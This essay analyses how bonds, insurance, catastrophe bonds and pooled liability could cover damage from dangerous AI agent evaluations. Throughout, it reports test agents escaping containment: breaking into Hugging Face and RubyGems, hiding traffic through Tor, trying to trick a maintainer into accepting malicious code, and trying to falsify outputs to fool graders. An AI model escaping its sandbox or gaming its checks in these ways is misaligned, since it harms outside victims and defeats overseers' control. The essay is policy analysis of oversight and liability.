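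Some proposals measure capability by the size of the model or the company. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them can't pay for. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue from AI products. These figures are easy to check, but they would be the same for a sealed test and a live test of the same model. Friedman also warns, when discussing ordinary regulation, that a fixed parameter threshold can miss smaller models that become dangerous.

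A formula that leaves out precautions does not reward them. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes a fee that the US government used to charge nuclear reactor operators for its promise to cover large losses. The fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower it only by designing a smaller plant, not by running the plant more carefully. Weil would let insurers base premiums on capability and safety evaluations as well as on computing power and how widely the developer deploys a model. A bond on one test should also reflect the quality of the sandbox and the monitoring, since the tester can improve both before the test begins.

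A regulator should first estimate the chance that containment is faulty, then how often an agent would take advantage of the fault. The number of runs is a poor guide to the risk on its own. Anthropic found about one break-in per 23,500 runs in its old records, and at that rate an evaluation of 5,000 runs would have a 19% chance of at least one break-in if the runs were independent. They are not, because a wrong setting that connects the test environment to the internet affects every run in that environment. Doubling the number of runs adds little danger if the environment is properly sealed, but may nearly double it if the environment is open.

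The longer an agent goes undetected, the more damage it can do. The malicious package from one of Anthropic's evaluations ran on 15 systems in about an hour. If an agent continued at that pace, it would reach 1,080 systems in three days, about as long as AISI took to notice its incident, and 4,320 in the 12 days that OpenAI took. At an assumed loss of $50,000 per system, the damage would be $54 million after three days and $216 million after 12. If monitoring stopped the agent within an hour, the damage would be $750,000.

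The number of systems the agent can reach limits how far the damage can grow. If a tester lets the agent connect to only 200 approved machines and the restriction holds, direct damage at $50,000 per machine can't exceed $10 million. An agent on the open internet that finds an unknown flaw in common software could reach every exposed machine running that software. With 100,000 such machines, the limit would be $5 billion.

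Spread between victims is the hardest input to estimate. Suppose each affected system passes the attack on to an average of R others, and each of those does the same. If R is below 1, the total number of affected systems is the number attacked directly multiplied by 1/(1 − R). The $54 million in the three-day case would become the following amounts once the attack had run its course:

| Average number of further victims per victim (R) | Multiplier | Total damage |
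|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $54 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | $108 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | $540 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | $5.4 billion |

If R is 1 or more, this formula gives no finite limit, and the attack continues until people stop it or it runs out of vulnerable machines. No one can measure R to within a few hundredths for an agent that hasn't been tested, yet raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the total tenfold. A realistic estimate would be a wide range, and the regulator would have to decide whether to base the bond on the middle of it or near the top.

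### Comparison with past cyber losses

Past cyber disasters provide a rough check on such calculations. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the crash cost the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion. Dividing that loss by all 8.5 million computers gives about $600 each, but the true average was higher because many of the computers belonged to organisations not covered by the estimate.

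CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then most of the damage was unavoidable. Quick detection limits the loss from an agent that breaks into companies one after another, but it would help much less if the agent got harmful code into an update that millions of machines install automatically.

The NotPetya malware of 2017 did spread by itself. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there through the networks of companies around the world, making their computers unusable. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya was designed to destroy data, whereas the agents in the 2026 evaluations were trying to get test answers and destroyed very little. It is therefore better evidence of the possible damage from an escaped agent than of the likely damage.

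The largest published estimates come from hypothetical scenarios. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Much of that would be lost output, and courts might not make anyone pay for it. For comparison, Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the cost of Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

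The invented evaluation's $1 billion outcome is a tenth of the loss from NotPetya. Its $100 billion outcome is ten times that loss, but less than 3% of the loss in the Lloyd's scenario. If the rarest outcome cost $3.5 trillion instead of $100 billion, the expected loss would rise from $2.1 million to about $36 million. The maximum probable loss at the 1-in-10,000 threshold would still be $1 billion, because that rule ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold. That makes the amount easier to calculate, but a developer planning a test that could cause a far greater catastrophe might not have to post any more security.

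### Whether staged bonds solve the circularity

To estimate R, the regulator needs to know whether the agent can write software that spreads by itself. Testers run dangerous evaluations partly to find that out, so the regulator would have to set the bond before the test, without one of the most important inputs.

One solution is to divide the evaluation into stages and recalculate the bond after each. Similarly, under the launch rules, the FAA normally sets separate amounts for ground preparations and for the flight, and it can revise its calculation at any time before the activity ends if it receives new information.

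Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model can write a fast-spreading worm. A live test has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion accident if the model has this ability, and no chance otherwise. The overall chance of the accident is 1 in 100,000, as in the invented evaluation. Before the live test, the tester runs an isolated test that would detect the ability 90% of the time if the model had it and would never give a false alarm.

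If the isolated test reveals the ability, the chance of the accident in a live test rises to 1 in 10,000, and the accident adds $10 million to the expected loss instead of $1 million. If the test reveals nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 1.1%. The chance of the accident then falls to about 1 in 900,000, and the accident adds about $110,000 to the expected loss.

Staging would therefore work well for a fee based on expected loss, since the isolated test changes this part of the fee by a factor of about 90. It would not change a bond based on the launch threshold of 1 in 10 million, because the maximum probable loss remains $100 billion whichever result the test gives. The isolated test would have to detect the ability more than 99% of the time to lower that loss.

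The isolated test would also need its own bond, which the regulator would have to set knowing even less. A modest flat sum might be reasonable if isolation were reliable, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an isolated evaluation. The tester could reduce the danger by starting with a few closely watched runs, or by giving the model only some of the tools it would have in the live test. But each restriction makes the result less informative, because an agent that fails to write a working worm with poor tools may succeed with better ones.

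Staged bonds would also reward weak testing. The bond for the live test would be smaller if the isolated test found little, so the developer would have a reason to try less hard to bring out the model's abilities. An independent tester that would not have to pay for the next bond could run the first stage instead. The stages would be most useful for checking containment. An unexpected internet connection during the first few runs would be a good reason to stop, whatever the agent had managed to do by then.

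### Who should calculate and who should check

In the oil industry, the operator estimates its own worst case and the regulator can raise the required amount. For space launches, the company supplies the data and the FAA does the calculation. The engineering firm ACTA helped the FAA develop its simulations, NASA tested one of the FAA's programs, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended regular reviews of the method.

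The launch approach is more trustworthy but slow. The FAA has up to 90 days to set the amount after it receives all the information it needs, while a pre-release AI assessment may take only two or three days. An AI regulator would have to do most of the work in advance by publishing a table of evaluation classes and letting testers reuse earlier inspections of the same environment. The FAA already lets a company certify that information from a previous application still applies.

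Trout doubts that a government agency could estimate AI risks well by itself, because the developers know much more about their systems. He proposes a programme in which developers pay the government a fee for each training run in return for cover against catastrophes. Its method of estimating risk could also be useful for evaluation bonds. An agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would supply the probabilities.

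The survey would use a technique called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what the others will answer, and the agency pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the experts predict that 20% of them will put the chance of an escape above 1 in 1,000, and 35% actually do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, an expert does best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others are also honest.

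Developers would still have an incentive to understate the danger to lower their fees. Trout would therefore leave out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, make sure most of those surveyed were independent, and fine anyone who colluded. The technique can bring out what experts privately believe, but if none of them has good evidence about a 1-in-10-million accident, the result will be an average of their guesses.

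Weil would leave risk assessment to insurers and have the government set only the minimum cover for different circumstances. He thinks the government could do this without judging which models are safe. This seems optimistic for evaluation bonds, because setting the minimum is the hardest part of the problem. Sureties could judge well whether a sandbox leaks, but a public body would still have to set the amounts.

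That body shouldn't also be a tester. AISI has as much relevant expertise as any government institute, but it runs dangerous evaluations itself and would in effect be setting the price of its own work. A separate regulator could publish the table and have independent inspectors check a sample of the environments that testers place in the cheaper classes. The regulator could also compare each estimate with the records of the finished test, including how long the tester took to notice anything unexpected, and move testers who had been too optimistic into a higher class next time.

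## Who could put up the money

A large developer could probably obtain a $1 billion bond for one evaluation if several sureties shared the risk, but a $100 billion bond almost certainly isn't available in the private market.

This would not be apparent from the price alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a surety charges 2% of the bond's amount per year and the tester needs cover for 30 days. A $1 billion bond would cost $1 billion × 2% × 30/365, or about $1.6 million. A $100 billion bond would cost about $164 million, which the richest developers could afford. If the regulator kept the bonds in force for a year in case victims came forward late, the fees would be $20 million and $2 billion.

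The larger bond would be poor value even if a surety offered it. In the invented evaluation with losses of up to $100 billion, the extra $99 billion of cover would cost about $163 million for 30 days and pay out about $1 million on average. Nearly all of the fee would go towards keeping capital available for an accident with a 1-in-100,000 chance.

Suppliers also differ in who finally bears the loss and in what victims can expect if the developer goes bankrupt.

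| Supplier | Who finally bears the loss | If the developer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Surety | The developer, if it can repay the surety | The surety pays and loses what it can't recover |
| Insurer | The insurer and its reinsurers | The insurer still pays valid claims |
| Bank, by letter of credit | The developer, if it can repay the bank | The bank pays and loses what it can't recover |
| Escrow | The developer | Victims can still claim the money set aside |
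| The developer's own guarantee | The developer | Victims compete with other creditors |
| Industry mutual | The member companies | The remaining members' money is available |
| Catastrophe-bond investors | The investors | The investors' money is available |
| Government | Taxpayers, less any fees collected | The government pays |

### Sureties

In the United States, a surety that writes bonds for the federal government normally needs the Treasury's approval. The Treasury lists approved companies and their limits in Circular 570. A surety may not risk more than 10% of its capital and surplus (roughly, its assets minus its liabilities) on a single bond, unless other companies take on the excess.

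A surety would therefore need $10 billion of capital and surplus to write a $1 billion bond alone, and only the largest American insurers have that much. Smaller insurers could share the bond.

A $100 billion bond would require $1 trillion in surplus, nearly all of the $1.1 trillion that Trout gives for American property and casualty insurers. Many of those insurers don't write surety bonds.

A surety would also commit much less than its legal limit to a risk it can't estimate. It sets its fee on the assumption that the developer will repay any claim. A rich developer could repay a claim for a small break-in, but a catastrophe might bankrupt it. A surety that wrote a worst-case bond would therefore in effect be selling insurance, and would want to charge for it as insurance.

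If a surety required a small contractor to post the full amount in cash as collateral, the contractor might as well put the cash in escrow and save the fee.

### Insurers

Most insurers are trying to reduce their exposure to AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a clause barring any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A liability policy with that clause could not serve as security for an agent evaluation.

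Insurers don't always use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Many existing policies don't mention AI, and some might pay for damage caused by an escaped agent. But a regulator could not rely on this "silent" cover, because a court might have to decide whether it applied. CSIS cites advice to corporate security chiefs to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the insurer may refuse to pay for what an agent did. A law that accepted insurance in place of a bond could require the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers agent tests with safeguards removed.

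Specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but only up to limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is less than a third of a $1 billion bond. It may also need that cover for lawsuits unrelated to evaluations.

Damages from a single serious break-in could exceed these limits. CSIS reports that Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI has not agreed. Although the request isn't a claim for damages, a court award of that size would exceed the limit of every specialist policy.

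Insurers hesitate partly because they can't put an upper limit on the possible loss or see how a customer uses AI. They also worry that one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. This could happen if a worm escaped and the same insurer covered both the tester and many of the companies whose computers the worm infected.

Two insurance-law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect concerns about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Trout and colleagues think that by 2030 insurers could offer billions in cover to companies that use AI agents, but only if the industry shares data and builds common tools for modelling catastrophes.

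*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government require insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. These estimates would help a regulator set bond amounts, though insurers may still refuse to cover a real disaster.

### Banks and escrow accounts

A bank that issues a letter of credit has to pay even if its customer has gone bankrupt, which makes the letter strong security. American national banks generally can't commit more than 15% of their capital to one customer without extra collateral, and letters of credit count towards that limit. A bank acting alone would need about $6.7 billion of capital to issue a $1 billion letter. For a $100 billion letter it would need about $667 billion, which is more than any American bank has.

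Banks usually set the fee for a letter of credit according to the customer's credit, much as they would for a loan, and the letter reduces what the customer can borrow for other purposes. A developer with strong finances might pay about as much as it would for a surety bond. But a bank that was confident the developer could repay it would have little reason to look at the sandbox.

The cost of escrow is the return the developer gives up on its money. If its capital costs 10% a year and the escrow account pays 4%, setting aside $1 billion for 30 days costs about $4.9 million, three times the surety's fee in the earlier example. The developer also needs to have the cash. Anthropic's record share offering raised about $81 billion, which would not cover a $100 billion deposit.

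### The developer's own guarantee

A company's own guarantee costs it almost nothing, and the largest developers look strong enough to give one. American coal companies looked strong enough too. A 1977 federal law requires mine operators to post security for restoring the land, but lets regulators accept a company's own promise, called a self-bond, if its finances are sound. One way to qualify was to have a tangible net worth of at least $10 million, debts of no more than 2.5 times net worth, and short-term assets of at least 1.2 times short-term debts. A company's self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States.

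Then coal prices fell. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Together, the three companies had about $2 billion of self-bonds. Wyoming had accepted about $411 million of self-bonds from Alpha but settled for a priority claim of $61 million during the bankruptcy. If Alpha had abandoned its mines there, the state could have counted on only about 15% of the promised amount.

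Taxpayers avoided the worst losses because most of the mines kept operating and the companies, or the buyers of their mines, replaced the self-bonds with outside security. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office still recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonding for coal mines.

Self-bonding would be riskier still for a worst-case evaluation. The coal companies failed because of the market, and their failure had little effect on the cost of restoring the land. An escaped agent could create an enormous claim and bankrupt the developer at the same time, even one that had passed a financial test the week before. Self-bonding makes more sense for ordinary losses, because a company as rich as Alphabet is very unlikely to go bankrupt over a $10 million break-in.

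A developer could also set up a captive, which is an insurance company it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. As CSIS points out, a captive mostly separates one part of the developer's balance sheet from the rest. Victims gain extra protection only if the captive buys cover from outside insurers or holds cash that the developer might otherwise have spent. Trout would not let developers satisfy an insurance mandate with a pure captive.

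### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have much more money than insurers do. In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds. A developer would pay investors a yearly return, called a coupon, for putting up money that they could lose in an AI disaster.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Investors would also demand a premium of four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain, bringing the coupon to 10% to 14% a year. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

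This is a small sum for a catastrophe. Even if each developer had its own share, that share would be only about $70 million to $100 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made cover compulsory. At the same prices, $5 billion of cover would cost $500 million to $700 million a year, and $100 billion would cost $10 billion to $14 billion. The market for catastrophe bonds, which mostly cover storms and earthquakes, was worth only about $60 billion at the end of 2025.

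Catastrophe bonds would also be expensive for a single test. At these rates, $1 billion of cover for 30 days would cost $8 million to $12 million, five to seven times the illustrative surety fee. Arranging the bond and finding investors would cost extra, so a developer would do better to buy a year's cover for all its tests.

Under the proposal, independent assessors would score each company's safety practices on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", and developers with safer scores would pay a smaller surcharge on the coupon. Trout and colleagues doubt that investors can make up for insurers' lack of information, because developers know far more about the risk than investors do and someone still has to assess it before the bond goes on sale. They note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

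An AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to fall, so investors could lose money on the bond and on their other holdings at once. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. They also argue that failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Weak demand could equally mean that investors did not understand the risk and preferred to buy something else.

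A separate proposal, for "AI risk bonds", addresses unpredictable behaviour by current AI systems. It would also hold investors' money in reserve, but it would let each developer define the event that triggers a payout. Auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to require. The proposal is based on a mathematical model of that return, not on an estimate of how much money investors might supply.

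As a simplified example, if safe investments return 4% and investors see a 2% chance of losing everything, they need a return of about 6.1% to do equally well on average. If the developer tells them so little that they raise their estimate to 5%, they need about 9.5%. A developer can therefore lower its costs by disclosing more.

The proposal also expects investors to penalise a developer that defines the payout event too narrowly, but they would have little reason to, because a narrower definition makes them less likely to lose their money. If a bond were compulsory, a developer could save money by choosing an event that rarely happens, so the regulator would have to write the definition.

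### How nuclear operators share the cost

The Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear liability, combines private insurance with a promise by all operators to pay for an accident at any one plant. If an accident costs more than the plant's $500 million of private insurance, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus up to 5% more for legal costs. With around 95 reactors, these contributions could total nearly $16 billion.

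Suppose an accident causes $10 billion in damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the operators pay the other $9.5 billion, or about $100 million per reactor. But the law limits the operators' payments to about $25 million per reactor per year, so collecting the money could take four years.

If the damage is $50 billion, the two layers provide a little over $16 billion, and the law caps liability at that amount. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but for commercial reactors the law doesn't commit the government to a particular sum. Under the law, Congress will review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public, so victims would depend on a future vote for the rest.

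No accident has required money from the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the private cover.

Operators don't have to set aside money for the second layer, which makes it much cheaper than a bond of the same size. It works because there are many reactors and the charge for each is small. Five AI developers would have to promise more than $3 billion each to match it, and $20 billion each to reach $100 billion. Nuclear operators can also usually keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, whereas an AI catastrophe could frighten investors away from every developer just when the developers had to pay.

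### Sharing the cost among AI developers

Several proposals would apply parts of the nuclear system to AI. They concern catastrophes or a company's risks in general, and none sets money aside for a single evaluation.

Friedman's plan for shared residual liability resembles the second layer of nuclear accident coverage, but without the private insurance beneath it. If a developer caused $100 billion in damage and could pay only $50 billion, the other frontier developers would owe the rest in proportion to their risk. One with 40% of their combined risk would pay $20 billion. The plan is modelled on the state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails.

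Developers could become careless if they expected rivals to pay for their accidents. Friedman's simplest remedy is to charge the other developers only after the responsible company has run out of money. He also considers charging them before that point, because a developer's failure could interrupt valuable safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy its assets. In that case, the contributions could be loans that the responsible company repays over time.

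Friedman expects developers to watch one another more closely if each may have to pay for the others' mistakes. They would have good reason to watch evaluations, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all relied on the same contractor. They could jointly inspect its test environments without revealing much about their own models, and Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to remove doubts about whether such cooperation is legal. But nobody would put up money before a test, and the other developers might be unable to pay after a large disaster.

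A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, could collect money in advance. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose one for frontier AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of members' incidents, and pool money for safety research. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the wider market for AI insurance.

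*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives as one precedent the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and spread good fire-prevention practices. The losses it covered were much smaller and more predictable than those from an escaped agent, because a house fire can destroy only a limited number of buildings.

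Trout and colleagues also point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that has helped nuclear utilities regulate themselves. It mainly covers the utilities' own property and the cost of long shutdowns, while a separate pool of insurers covers harm to the public. The mutual is therefore better evidence that competitors will inspect one another than that they will pay for harm to the public.

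If five developers each paid $1 billion a year into a mutual and there were no claims, the fund would reach $25 billion after five years and $100 billion after 20, ignoring investment income. It could cover an ordinary evaluation bond much sooner. It could also issue bonds for contractors and non-profits that no surety would accept, if its members agreed to carry the risk.

### Government cover

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme losses. In the nuclear system, insurers pay for smaller accidents and the industry as a whole pays for large ones. Stetler's pool would suit break-ins like those seen in 2026, but the government would become responsible for large losses sooner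 than in the nuclear system.

CSIS prefers a structure closer to the nuclear one, with federal money covering losses beyond the industry's share. It advises Congress to prepare this backstop but to wait for better data on losses before setting its size. It also warns that, while regulators know where every nuclear reactor is, a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies that have built it into their products.

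The objection is weaker for evaluations, because a regulator could know who was running each one and when. In that respect, evaluations resemble reactors more closely than models on sale do, although an escaped agent could cause damage far beyond its test environment.

A government could sell catastrophe cover for each dangerous evaluation, much as Trout's 2024 proposal would have it do for each training run. It wouldn't need to set aside $100 billion beforehand, because it can borrow after a disaster. In the invented evaluation, the tester could post a $1 billion private bond and pay the government about $1 million, the average cost of losses above the bond, to cover those losses. Private cover for the same losses would cost $163 million at 2% a year, if anyone offered it.

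Such a low fee is fair only if the estimated chance of a catastrophe is right. If the true chance of the $100 billion accident were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the government would have to charge about $99 million to break even. Politicians might also keep the fee low to please developers. Stetler counts flood reinsurance among the precedents, but the federal flood insurance programme has undercharged many homeowners. It owes the Treasury more than $20 billion, even though Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017.

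Trout and colleagues regard the federal backstop for terrorism insurance as a plain subsidy and say there is evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. The nuclear programme, by contrast, has earned the government a modest surplus. They argue that a government that agrees in advance to cover AI catastrophes can demand security measures and fees in return. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of what models can do, which no private assessor could produce.

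When the government runs the test, it already bears much of this risk. If AISI had to post a bond backed by the British Treasury, the same taxpayers would compensate victims with or without the bond. A legislature could instead authorise AISI to pay valid claims.

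## When the bond would pay and when it would be returned

Whoever puts up the money needs to know what would trigger payment and when their obligation ends. The best rule for a break-in is probably to freeze the money once someone confirms the intrusion, then pay after an agency has checked the claim. Deciding when to return the money is harder, because nobody can be sure that an agent left nothing behind.

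### From the first sign of intrusion to payment

Suppose the freight company in the earlier example finds that its booking records are gone. It saves its logs, hires investigators and calls the police. It doesn't know that an AI agent wiped the records, so it doesn't know that a $10 million bond exists. Before the bond can pay, someone has to connect the damage to a test.

Hugging Face and OpenAI linked the breach at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents partly by chance. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, the companies compared their findings, and the stolen credentials matched. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account on another company's platform where OpenAI's agents had stored files. The companies' first public accounts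 still described different routes into the system, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

A regulator could speed this up by keeping a confidential register of when each bonded test ran and which network addresses and accounts it used. The freight company would send in its logs, and the regulator would check them against the register. If they matched, the company would file a claim for its $6 million loss. If the developer accepted the claim, the company could be paid within weeks. If not, payment would depend on the trigger, the event or finding that makes the bond pay.

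### Three possible triggers

| Trigger | Likely speed | Main errors | Who can dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | Years | Victims who can't afford to sue get nothing | The tester and usually the surety, at trial and on appeal |
| Agency finding | Months | The agency may decide on incomplete evidence | The tester, surety and victim, before the agency and then in court |
| Measurable event | Days | The event may be harmless, or the definition may miss a harmful one | The tester, surety and victim, but only over whether the event occurred |

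A court judgment is the most reliable trigger for payment, but victims might never obtain one when they most need the bond, because a developer's bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against it. A statute could solve this by letting victims sue the surety directly.

An agency could decide sooner if it had the power to collect evidence. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) notes that three researchers had six days to examine more than a million message-board entries. OpenAI restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to analyse the data. A surety could reasonably refuse to pay on such evidence. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recommends that California's emergency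 services office be able to compel records and testimony after an AI incident and examine the systems involved. An agency ruling on bond claims would need similar powers.

If the bond pays out when a measurable event occurs, that event is quick to establish but hard to define well. A trigger of "confirmed unauthorised access" to an outsider's system would have covered the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. It might have missed AISI's most serious case, in which an agent tried to trick a maintainer into accepting malicious code. A trigger of "any unplanned internet access" would have included the Moonshot test, which harmed nobody.

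AI Frontiers considers three triggers for catastrophe bonds: court judgments, measurable events, and total AI losses across the industry. The industry-wide trigger avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but it makes no sense for a bond on one test, because a careful tester could lose its bond over other companies' accidents.

### Freezing the money first

AI Frontiers also suggests combining triggers. A specified technical failure would put the money in escrow, and a court's confirmation of liability would release it to victims. For an evaluation bond, the first trigger would stop the bond from expiring and require the surety to keep the money available.

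At the illustrative fee of 2% a year, mistakenly freezing a $100 million bond for 60 days would cost about $330,000, whereas mistakenly paying it out could cost $100 million. The law could therefore broadly define the event that triggers a freeze. So that a competitor could not keep a bond frozen with a flimsy accusation, the freeze could lapse after 60 days unless the agency found reasonable grounds for the claim.

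If the bond paid out only after a court ruling, victims would still go unpaid for years. A better second step would be to have an agency decide the claim, with a right of appeal. The agency could also advance a small part of the bond for urgent costs, such as forensic specialists, and recover the advance if the claim failed.

### Proving whose agent did it

A victim may not be able to identify the tester from its own logs. AISI's agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and OpenAI's agents worked partly through an application belonging to a Modal customer. According to the post-mortem excerpt that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack because it recovered the agent's logs from a code sandbox the agent had used and matched them with its own records.

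The evidence is much weaker without such logs, as the RubyGems attack shows. To link the attack to OpenAI, Kitts and colleagues relied on clues such as "oai" in the names of packages and their supposed authors, and on similarities to other agents that OpenAI had acknowledged as its own. OpenAI was still investigating the link in September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

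Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI described the tasks as benign. That description could defeat a claim on an evaluation bond even if the agents were OpenAI's, because the bond would cover only dangerous evaluations. A legislature could put the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer's agents caused harm while a bond was in force, the bond would apply unless the developer's records showed that the agents were doing something other than the evaluation it covered.

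A tester would have to keep records of every command and its output, all network traffic with exact times, the accounts the agents used and every credential they obtained. It should also record the model version, the safeguards it removed, the sandbox settings, and any alerts and how staff responded. LawAI proposes that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Because testers may discover an incident late, they would also need to keep the records of tests that seemed uneventful.

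The agents must not be able to alter these records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or falsify their outputs to fool automated graders, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors used. The records also need strong protection from outsiders, because a full log of a break-in contains the stolen passwords. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute now monitors evaluations as they run, which should help it notice incidents while the evidence is fresh.

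### Proving that the agent caused the loss

Causation is hard to prove when credentials are stolen. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too. If a criminal used one of those credentials six months later, the user would struggle to prove that the criminal got it because of the agent. If an agent had published a credential or passed it to an outside service, the law could presume for a limited time that any misuse of the credential was connected to the agent.

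The bond should cover whatever any agent does in the tester's evaluation, regardless of who built the model, because several agents may contribute to the same loss and dividing the blame between them would be mostly guesswork. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated it on a shared message board. In AISI's exercise, a model from Anthropic took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions and one from OpenAI took the other two. One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

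If two testers' agents damage the same company, how much each bond would pay depends on state law. Suppose the loss is $8 million and a court holds one tester 70% responsible and the other 30%. In some states, each would owe only its share, so the first tester's bond would pay $5.6 million, and the victim would lose $2.4 million if the second tester had neither a bond nor money. In others, the victim could collect the full $8 million from the first tester's bond, and the surety or the first tester would have to seek the remaining $2.4 million from the second.

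The victim may also be partly at fault. Most states reduce damages by the victim's share of the blame, and a few bar the claim altogether. If the freight company had ignored security alerts and a court held it 25% responsible, it would receive $4.5 million of its $6 million. Hugging Face could face the argument that it was partly at fault because it failed to escalate alerts. A legislature might decide not to count ordinary security weaknesses against the victim, since the tester chose to run an agent that was good at finding them. Companies would still have a reason to maintain their security, because they would have to protect themselves from criminals.

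### Which losses the bond covers

Courts often refuse to award compensation for purely financial loss. In Robins Dry Dock v. Flint (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The Supreme Court refused to compensate that company. The freight company's customers would be in a similar position if their deliveries were late. The freight company's own claim could depend on whether the court treats erased data as damaged property, and courts disagree about that.

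A statute could settle which losses the bond covers by listing them. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lets people claim earnings lost because of a spill even if they don't own the damaged property. A bond law could cover the costs of investigating a break-in, restoring data, replacing credentials and notifying customers, plus lost income at any company whose systems the agent entered. Covering those companies' customers as well could multiply the number of claims and leave less money for each victim.

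Borrowing a definition from existing AI law would be risky. The EU's AI Act counts "serious harm to property" as a serious incident, but LawAI says that "property" in the Act appears to mean physical objects. A bond with the same wording might exclude nearly every loss from the 2026 evaluations.

If valid claims exceed the bond, paying them in order of arrival would favour companies that discover the damage early. The agency could instead set a deadline for claims and pay the same proportion of each one. With $25 million of claims on a $10 million bond, each victim would receive 40 cents per dollar claimed. Nobody could receive a final payment until the deadline passed.

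### When the money could be returned

Regulators return mine reclamation bonds in stages. *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1983) allows a regulator to release 60% of the bond once the operator has refilled and reshaped the land. The regulator can release more once plants are growing, but must keep enough to pay someone else to replant. The rest normally stays in place for at least five years, or ten in dry regions.

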